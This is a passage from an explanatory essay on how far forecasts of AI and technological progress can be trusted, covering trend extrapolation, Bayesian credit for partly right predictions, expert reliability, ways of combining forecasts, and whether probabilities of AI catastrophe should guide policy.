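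Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but they found that the breaks were not big or frequent enough to make forecasting useless. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied, although they had fewer records to test this. Coal power stations became cheaper to build until about 1980 and then more expensive. Rules that require cleaner or safer power can also raise its cost, even as the engineering improves.

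A trend is most likely to break when all the techniques behind it depend on one thing, such as a scarce material or a single source of money, because they can then fail together instead of making up for one another's failures. For example, the growth of computing power for AI depends heavily on how much companies will spend, so a collapse in investment would slow it regardless of which chips they were buying.

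### Popper and the invention of the wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more basic objection to forecasts of this kind. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he rejected the idea that a science of history could predict the future as physics predicts the movement of planets. In a summary quoted on the blog ayjay, he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that people can't predict by scientific methods how their knowledge will grow. They therefore can't predict the future course of history either, and Popper concluded that there can be no "theoretical history" corresponding to theoretical physics.

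An essay in Mises Wire treats the claim about the growth of knowledge as the key step. Popper's reason was that people can't know what they will discover before they discover it. If a scientist could work out next year's discovery now, she would already have made it.

To predict an invention fully, one has to describe it, which amounts to inventing it. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in his 1981 book *After Virtue*, crediting the idea to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. The forecaster has now invented the wheel, so nobody can invent it in the next ten years.

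But the forecaster could have given a partial description. "Within ten years someone will find a much easier way to move heavy loads" describes what the invention does without describing how it works. The listener can understand this, and both of them can give it a probability and check it later. Farmer and Lafond do something similar when they forecast a range of costs without naming a single future improvement. They remark that forecasting innovation might seem an "oxymoron", since people think of innovation as unexpected.

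Popper might not have objected, since he accepted that a theory can predict what will happen under given conditions and can rule some events out. His argument counts against claims to know the details of future discoveries, but it doesn't show that it's impossible to estimate how soon researchers will solve a problem.

MacIntyre's example helps explain why results can be easier to foresee than methods. People can describe a result completely before anyone knows how to achieve it. For example, "a machine that beats the world chess champion" was as clear in 1957 as it is now. But forecasters can give a more informative description of a method only as they get closer to inventing it.

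The wheel is also a poor guide to AI because describing a wheel is nearly enough to make one, while researchers knew about neural networks for decades before anyone could build one that wrote essays. Many researchers had considered and rejected neural networks, so their mistake was about which known idea would work. Popper and MacIntyre's argument is stronger for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because nobody could have described it in 1988 without inventing it.

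### How much credit a lucky-looking hit deserves

If a forecaster gets the result right but the method wrong, it isn't obvious whether the success should make us trust her more. We can work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, if we are willing to estimate the probabilities it requires.

Take 100 skilled forecasters and 100 lucky ones, who know little and sometimes guess right. Suppose skilled forecasters get the result right 60 per cent of the time and name the right method in half of those cases. Lucky forecasters get the result right 20 per cent of the time and name the right method in a tenth of those cases. Each makes one forecast:

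| Outcome | Skilled forecasters | Lucky forecasters | Chance that such a forecaster is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right result, right method | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| Right result, wrong method | 30 | 18 | 62.5% |
| Wrong result | 40 | 80 | 33% |

The last column gives the share of forecasters in each row who are skilled. For a right result with the wrong method, it is 30 ÷ (30 + 18), or 62.5 per cent. Before the forecast, the chance that the forecaster was skilled was 50 per cent. Getting the result right is therefore evidence of skill, but much weaker evidence than if she had also named the method.

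These numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the conclusion. If skilled forecasters named the method in 80 per cent of their successes, only 12 skilled forecasters would have the right result with the wrong method, against 18 lucky ones. The chance that a forecaster with that record was skilled would then fall from 50 to 40 per cent. In a field where skilled forecasters usually know the method, getting the method wrong is evidence against skill. AI has not been such a field, because so few people foresaw deep learning. A wrong method should therefore count only mildly against an old forecast about AI.

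The starting odds that a forecaster is skilled also matter, and they should probably be lower if people remember the forecast only because it came true. If only one forecaster in ten is skilled, predicting the right result but the wrong method raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 10 to about 16 per cent, while predicting both correctly raises it to 62.5 per cent. One famous success is therefore weak evidence of skill if the forecaster was wrong about the method.

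A longer record gives better evidence of skill. Starting again from even odds, three forecasts that got the result right but the method wrong would raise the chance that the forecaster is skilled to about 82 per cent, if they were independent. Three forecasts that all follow from the same belief about computer prices provide evidence closer to that of one success than three.

The calculation also treats forecasting skill as a single ability. A forecaster may be very good at extending trends and poor at understanding what drives them. Her successes would then be a reason to trust the next date she predicts, but not her advice about which research to fund.

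### Excuses after a miss

Giving credit for a partly right forecast is fair, but forecasters can also use it to avoid admitting that they were wrong. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock lists seven defences that his experts used when their predictions failed:

- The conditions for the prediction were never met.
- An outside event that nobody could have expected upset everything.
- It almost happened.
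- It hasn't happened yet, but only the timing was off.
- Politics is too unpredictable for the result to mean anything.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite mistake would have been worse.
- Unlikely things sometimes happen, and this was one of them.

Any of these defences can be true. For example, a warning about a disaster may be worth giving even if the disaster is unlikely. But people use the defences selectively. Collins reports that experts often said their own forecasts had been near misses, but hardly anyone applied the same reasoning to forecasters who correctly predicted that an event wouldn't happen but were nearly wrong. Some who began confident ended up sounding like radical sceptics about all forecasting.

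Tetlock tried changing his scoring to allow for these defences, but found no adjustment that closed the gap between the hedgehogs and the foxes. Hedgehogs also complained that his questions covered too short a period for the great trends they believed in to appear. Even with more time, only a few of them could have been right, because they had very different ideologies and believed in different trends.

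A forecaster who claims partial credit for a missed prediction can usefully be tested by whether she would accept the same defence from a rival. It also matters whether something she wrote beforehand supports it. "The conditions were never met" is a fair defence if she stated the conditions in her forecast. "Only the timing was off" is fair if she gave a range of dates, or if the error falls within an independent margin, such as the 30 per cent that Fye's team used. Under that rule, someone who predicted in 2020 that machines would translate novels by 2030 could claim credit for the date if the machine arrived in 2032, but only for the result if it arrived in 2041.

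The claim that "it would have happened anyway, by some other route" needs the same treatment. In a 1998 study, Tetlock described experts who admitted that history could have taken a different turn but insisted that other forces would soon have brought it back to the path their theory required. They were making the argument from several routes after the event. That argument deserves credit if the forecaster said beforehand that there were several routes, or gave evidence for the result that didn't depend on the route she favoured. If she calculated her date from a particular method and that method failed, she no longer had grounds for the date, even if it later turned out to be right.

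### What the mechanism is still needed for

A forecaster with a reliable trend line still has reason to study the mechanism, because it can show where the trend will stop. The cost of electricity from coal, for example, includes the cost of building the power station and the cost of the fuel. Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40 per cent of the total, and the price of coal has shown no lasting fall in 150 years.

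Suppose that coal power costs 100, of which 40 is fuel, and that everything except the fuel gets 10 per cent cheaper each year. The total falls by 6 in the first year. A forecaster who extended that 6 per cent fall would expect a cost of 29 after twenty years. The actual cost would be about 47, and it could never go below 40 unless coal became cheaper or power stations used less of it. Farmer and Lafond calculate that even doubling the efficiency of a typical station, which would be spectacular, would only match what solar modules achieve in about seven and a half years. Someone looking only at the early trend could not see these limits.

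The mechanism also shows which actions would change the outcome, but a good forecasting record may not reveal the mechanism. Moore's law relates falling costs to time, while Wright's law relates them to the total amount produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two rules' errors on past data. In the vast majority of cases, the errors are in the same direction and similar in size.

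This happens because production often grows at a fairly steady rate. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 20 per cent, as in the earlier example of Wright's law. If total production grows by 30 per cent a year, cost falls by about 8 per cent a year. A forecaster who believes in Moore's law will see that 8 per cent in the records and make the same forecast as one who believes in Wright's law, so we can't tell from their accuracy which of them understands the cause.

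Now suppose a government pays manufacturers to produce more, and total production grows by 60 per cent a year. The two forecasts, which agreed before the subsidy, now differ. If Wright's law describes the cause, costs will fall by about 14 per cent a year. If costs simply fall with time, they will keep falling by 8 per cent a year, and the subsidy will not have sped up progress.

Governments would face the same problem if they tried to slow AI by limiting computer chips. The effect would depend on how much progress came from more chips and how much from better methods. Cotra's model underestimated algorithmic progress, so a government that had relied on it would probably have overestimated the effect of a limit. The size of that error is uncertain, because researchers also need chips to develop and test better methods.

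## How much weight to give expert forecasts

A government deciding whether to limit computer chips must judge how much to trust a forecast years before anyone can check it. Asking whether the forecaster has had a chance to learn about the kind of thing she is forecasting is more useful than relying on her confidence, which is a poor guide.

### Where expert judgement is reliable

In the early 1990s, psychologists disagreed about whether experts had good judgement. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that they had studied different kinds of expert. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Other psychologists had studied fields like physics, where the subject is more stable, and had formed a higher opinion of experts. Shanteau listed astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts among the occupations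 with real expertise, and stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts among those that did poorly. Nurses, doctors and auditors were on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others.

Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments on how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein for admiring studies of fire commanders. The two psychologists had expected to disagree but largely agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. An experienced nurse can sometimes sense that a newborn baby has an infection before the blood test shows it, because she has seen many such babies and soon learns whether she was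 right. A stockbroker gets plenty of feedback but can learn little from it, because any public sign that a share will rise should already be reflected in its price.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease.

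Kahneman and Klein call long-term political forecasting "simply impossible". That now looks too strong, since specialists did very well over 25 years at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The two conditions are still a useful test, and AI forecasts differ greatly in how well they meet them.

A forecast of a benchmark score one year ahead meets these conditions fairly well, because scores often follow a trend and forecasters soon learn the result. But forecasters have had only a few years of practice, and the trend can change, as it did in 2024. A correct forecast may also reveal little about what AI can do. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 came close to human experts on the MMLU exam questions in 2023. Researchers then found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the test in training.

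An effect on jobs five years ahead is much harder to forecast. Someone who waits for each result before making the next forecast will see six results in a thirty-year career, and recessions and new laws will make each one difficult to interpret. The people who know most about AI also may not know much about employment. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are expert at some parts of their work and not others, and that this makes them overconfident, because they carry the confidence they earned on one task over to another. Hinton's remark about radiologists is a good example.

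AGI fails the test because it has never arrived, which means nobody has had any feedback on predicting it. Some of the inputs to an AGI forecast do better, because researchers can measure them every year. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust evidence, and specific dates for AGI as weak evidence. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how well it predicts a date. Sarma and colleagues also give a high rating to the general shift towards earlier dates, because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models. That rating seems generous, since forecasters read each other's work and the paper warns that shared social networks can lead to shared errors.

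Where cues are weak, a simple formula usually does at least as well as a person. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formula did better in 63, the professionals did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Much of the formula's advantage comes from always giving the same answer to the same facts, which people don't do. Simple cost models have also done better than energy experts, and Armstrong and colleagues preferred models to expert judgement for AI. But a formula needs reasonably stable conditions and a set of similar past cases, and AGI has no past cases.

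### Combining several forecasters

When experts disagree, someone has to combine their answers. Suppose three experts forecast when a machine will translate novels as well as a professional translator. Ada says 2029, Ben says 2033 and Cleo says 2060.

The median is 2033, and the simple average is 2041. The median would be the same if Cleo had said 2100, so one wild guess can't distort it, but it also doesn't reflect how far her forecast is from the others.

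Weighting by record gives more influence to people who have been accurate before. Suppose Ben's earlier forecasts were off by two years on average, and Ada's and Cleo's by four. If each person's weight is inversely proportional to their average error, Ben gets half the weight and the others a quarter each. The combined date is then 2039.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a stricter method, which analysts have used for risks such as nuclear accidents. He asks experts test questions whose answers he knows and they don't. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should have a 5 per cent chance of being below the low value, a 5 per cent chance of being above the high value, and an equal chance of being above or below the middle value.

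Cooke then calculates a calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. An expert could get a good score just by giving enormous ranges, so he multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ones:

weight = calibration × informativeness

Suppose there are ten test questions. Ada's and Cleo's ranges contain all ten answers, with five on each side of their middle values, so both have a calibration score of about 0.55. Ben's ranges miss six answers, three at each end, and he scores about 0.002. If Cleo's ranges are three times as informative as Ada's, Cleo gets about 75 per cent of the weight, Ada 25 per cent and Ben almost none. (In full, Cooke's method averages the experts' whole probability distributions, but averaging their dates shows the effect.)

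| Method | Combined date |
|---|---|
| Median | 2033 |
| Simple average | 2041 |
| Weighting by past errors | 2039 |
| Cooke's weights | 2052 |

Ben gets the most weight by one method and almost none by another, because his central guesses were close but his ranges were far too narrow.

Each method of combining forecasts needs something that AI forecasting lacks. A median works best when people make different mistakes, and AI forecasters often make the same one. Weighting people by their record requires similar earlier forecasts that have come due. Nobody has any for AGI, and accuracy on near-term questions has not predicted people's views of the distant future. Sarma and colleagues conclude there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters. Cooke's method needs test questions that resemble the real one. An organiser could write ten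 good questions about unpublished benchmark scores, and this would be worth trying because the method penalises the overconfidence that Carlini found among his readers. Writing ten questions that resemble the arrival of AGI would be much harder.

The method of combining forecasts matters even more for very small probabilities. Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01, 1 and 30 per cent. Their average is about 10 per cent, nearly all of which comes from the third expert. Another method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability, which gives about 0.75 per cent.

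Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, estimates a 1.6 per cent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. In the online discussion of the essay, one participant preferred averaging odds by default but accepted that there was a reasonable case for simple averages. A simple average suits someone who thinks one of the experts is right but has no idea which, while averaging odds makes more sense if the experts' forecasts are all imperfect readings of the same evidence.

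### Whether probabilities of disaster should guide policy

Estimates of the chance of disaster differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think governments should ignore such estimates. They compare them with estimates that people can justify. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have seen many small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones happen. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither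 similar past cases nor a reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call their estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Some critics of using expert forecasts in policy argue from legitimacy as well as accuracy. In their view, a government that restricts the open release of AI models burdens people who may reasonably disagree, so it owes them a reason they can examine. A median of several guesses, such as 3 per cent, is a weak reason. These critics do not object to forecasts of benchmarks or economic effects, where forecasters can build up a record.

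They also argue that a good forecasting record elsewhere can't show whether someone overestimates the probability of very rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. It would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably, using the Brier score, that the other forecaster is better.

That figure is misleading because it comes from comparing average scores on two different sets of questions, most of which are about fairly likely events. A much quicker check is to look only at the events that a forecaster gave a 1 per cent chance. If she has given 300 independent events a 1 per cent chance and none has happened, she is probably overestimating, since accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). That is still a lot of questions, and they would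 be about things other than human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the lack of similar cases holds.

A reader commenting on the essay pointed out a larger problem with their position. They also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They anticipate this objection and reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

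Scott Alexander defends using imperfect forecasts in his Astral Codex Ten review of Biological Anchors. He describes a "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", in which people notice that a forecast might be wrong and conclude that they can keep assuming nothing unusual will happen. Cotra's forecast of 2053 could be wrong in either direction, so her model's uncertainty was no reason to expect a later date. Alexander recommends treating forecasts as small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful for policy.

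Anyone who decides what to do about AI acts on some belief about its future. A stated forecast, unlike a politician's hunch, at least lets other people find its mistakes. Critics could identify the weak estimate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's model because she had published the estimate and said how little work she had put into it.

However, officials may treat a published number as more than a small update. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 per cent. A bad range can also be worse than none if people believe it. For example, a planner who took Cotra's range literally would have felt safe ignoring the dates that are now typical.

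A third approach is to look for policies that make sense under many different forecasts. Suppose that a disaster would cost £50 billion, and that AI experts put its chance at 3 per cent and superforecasters at 0.38 per cent. A measure certain to prevent it is worth buying if the chance of disaster is greater than the measure's cost divided by £50 billion:

| Cost of the measure | Chance needed to justify it | On the AI experts' figure | On the superforecasters' figure |
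|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 0.2% | Buy | Buy |
| £1 billion | 2% | Buy | Don't buy |
| £10 billion | 20% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The government needs to settle the dispute between the two groups only for the £1 billion measure. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that suit a range of estimates, though they want them to help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who criticised them asked, fairly, whether the policies should also help if the risk is high.

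The table assumes that everyone agrees on the size of the loss. If someone counts human extinction as an almost unlimited loss, nearly any precaution passes the test at nearly any probability. Sarma and colleagues give the same warning, and add that the losses from excessive caution are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions people never pursued.

Sarma and colleagues recommend matching each kind of policy to something that officials can observe. Officials should base security measures on what AI can demonstrably do, and act before companies release it. They can base help for workers on job losses and wages, although these programmes take years to set up. They should keep supporting research regardless of the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also suggest signs that should make planners reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away, such as AI completing several-week software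 projects without help or automating more than half of AI research.

Waiting for a warning sign doesn't remove the need to forecast, though. If a government starts building a testing centre when the sign appears, and the centre takes two years to build but the danger arrives in one, the centre will open a year too late. Someone has to estimate the time between sign and danger in advance. The most informative signs may also be hidden inside companies. Much of the evidence for METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, had to stay out of the published version. And officials may see a sign and do nothing. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and that no single one changed policy dramatically. They therefore advise against automatic "trip wires" and prefer regular reviews informed by the signs. This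 approach is more realistic but makes it easier to put off a decision.

### Who gains from a forecast

Nearly everyone who publishes a forecast about AI has something to gain from it. Company leaders who predict rapid progress can attract investors and staff, though they may also attract regulators. Safety researchers get more attention and funding if danger seems near. Narayanan and Kapoor think a high estimate of the chance of doom has also become a way for people in the AI safety community to show their commitment, and that worried people are more likely to take up forecasting.

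They also suggest that scoring rules reward high estimates of rare disasters. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls an event impossible if it then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of her range. But they concede in a footnote that her best choice is the average of what she thinks possible. If she considers 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely to be the true risk, she should both believe and report about 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times the lowest figure but only half the highest.

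Critics have incentives too. Someone known for calling AI overhyped would find it embarrassing to change position, and has readers who expect to hear the same view again. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued at length that AI is a "normal technology", so a sudden transformation would count against their best-known thesis. Hickman discloses that she works for Metaculus, which publishes the kind of forecast she defends.

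A motive for making a prediction makes it less informative, but doesn't show that it is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI within three years, and then hears a company head predict it. If he would predict it 90 per cent of the time when it was coming and 10 per cent when it was not, the listener's estimate should rise to 86 per cent. If he would still predict it 60 per cent of the time when it was not coming, because doing so helps to raise money, the estimate should rise only to 50. If he would predict it just as often either way, the estimate should stay at 40. The motive alone never justifies going below 40, so "they're just selling something" is a reason to ignore the prediction and look for other evidence, not to believe the opposite. Alexander lists accusations of hype and scaremongering among the bad criticisms of Cotra's model for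 much the same reason.

A company's spending is more informative than its statements, because spending costs it something. That is partly why Sarma and colleagues rate investment so highly as evidence, though they accept that markets can be irrational. A forecast that goes against the speaker's interest, such as a company head's prediction that progress will slow, also deserves extra weight.

Incentives can affect the results as well as the forecasts. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public ranking that was specially tuned and differed substantially from the version it released. A forecaster who predicts a benchmark score is partly predicting how companies will behave, though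 neither case proves that a score was false.

A forecast can help make itself true. Gordon Moore said that his law about computer chips became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. Predictions of AGI may work the same way by attracting investment. A warning can also prevent what it predicts, and then a scorer will mark it as wrong.

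### How official bodies handle the uncertainty

A group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report for governments. The first edition came out in January 2025. The group had planned to report once a year, but according to Sarma and colleagues, AI advanced too quickly for that. It published updates in October and November, and a full second edition in February 2026. More frequent assessments make officials less dependent on a long-range forecast, but also give them less time to act on each assessment.

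Sarma and colleagues wrote their RAND review mainly for American officials, and it does not endorse any date for AGI. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which a government should plan for without waiting for experts to agree on the odds. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date of AGI would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy. An official who hears only that an event has a 20 per cent chance doesn't learn whether she could change that chance.

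They also recommend that organisations independent of the AI companies test the influential timeline models and compare them with events. This would address a weakness, since the people who build the models do much of the checking. The review itself shows how much checking is needed, because it repeats the claim that experts and non-experts predict alike, which Grace had traced to a spreadsheet error. It also describes leading models as far below expert level on FrontierMath, where AI reached 94 per cent within months.

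Planning for scenarios still involves some judgement of probability. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to choose scenarios that are plausible, have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation. Calling a scenario plausible is a rough judgement of its probability. Officials can disagree about that judgement just as they can about a number, but nobody can score it afterwards.
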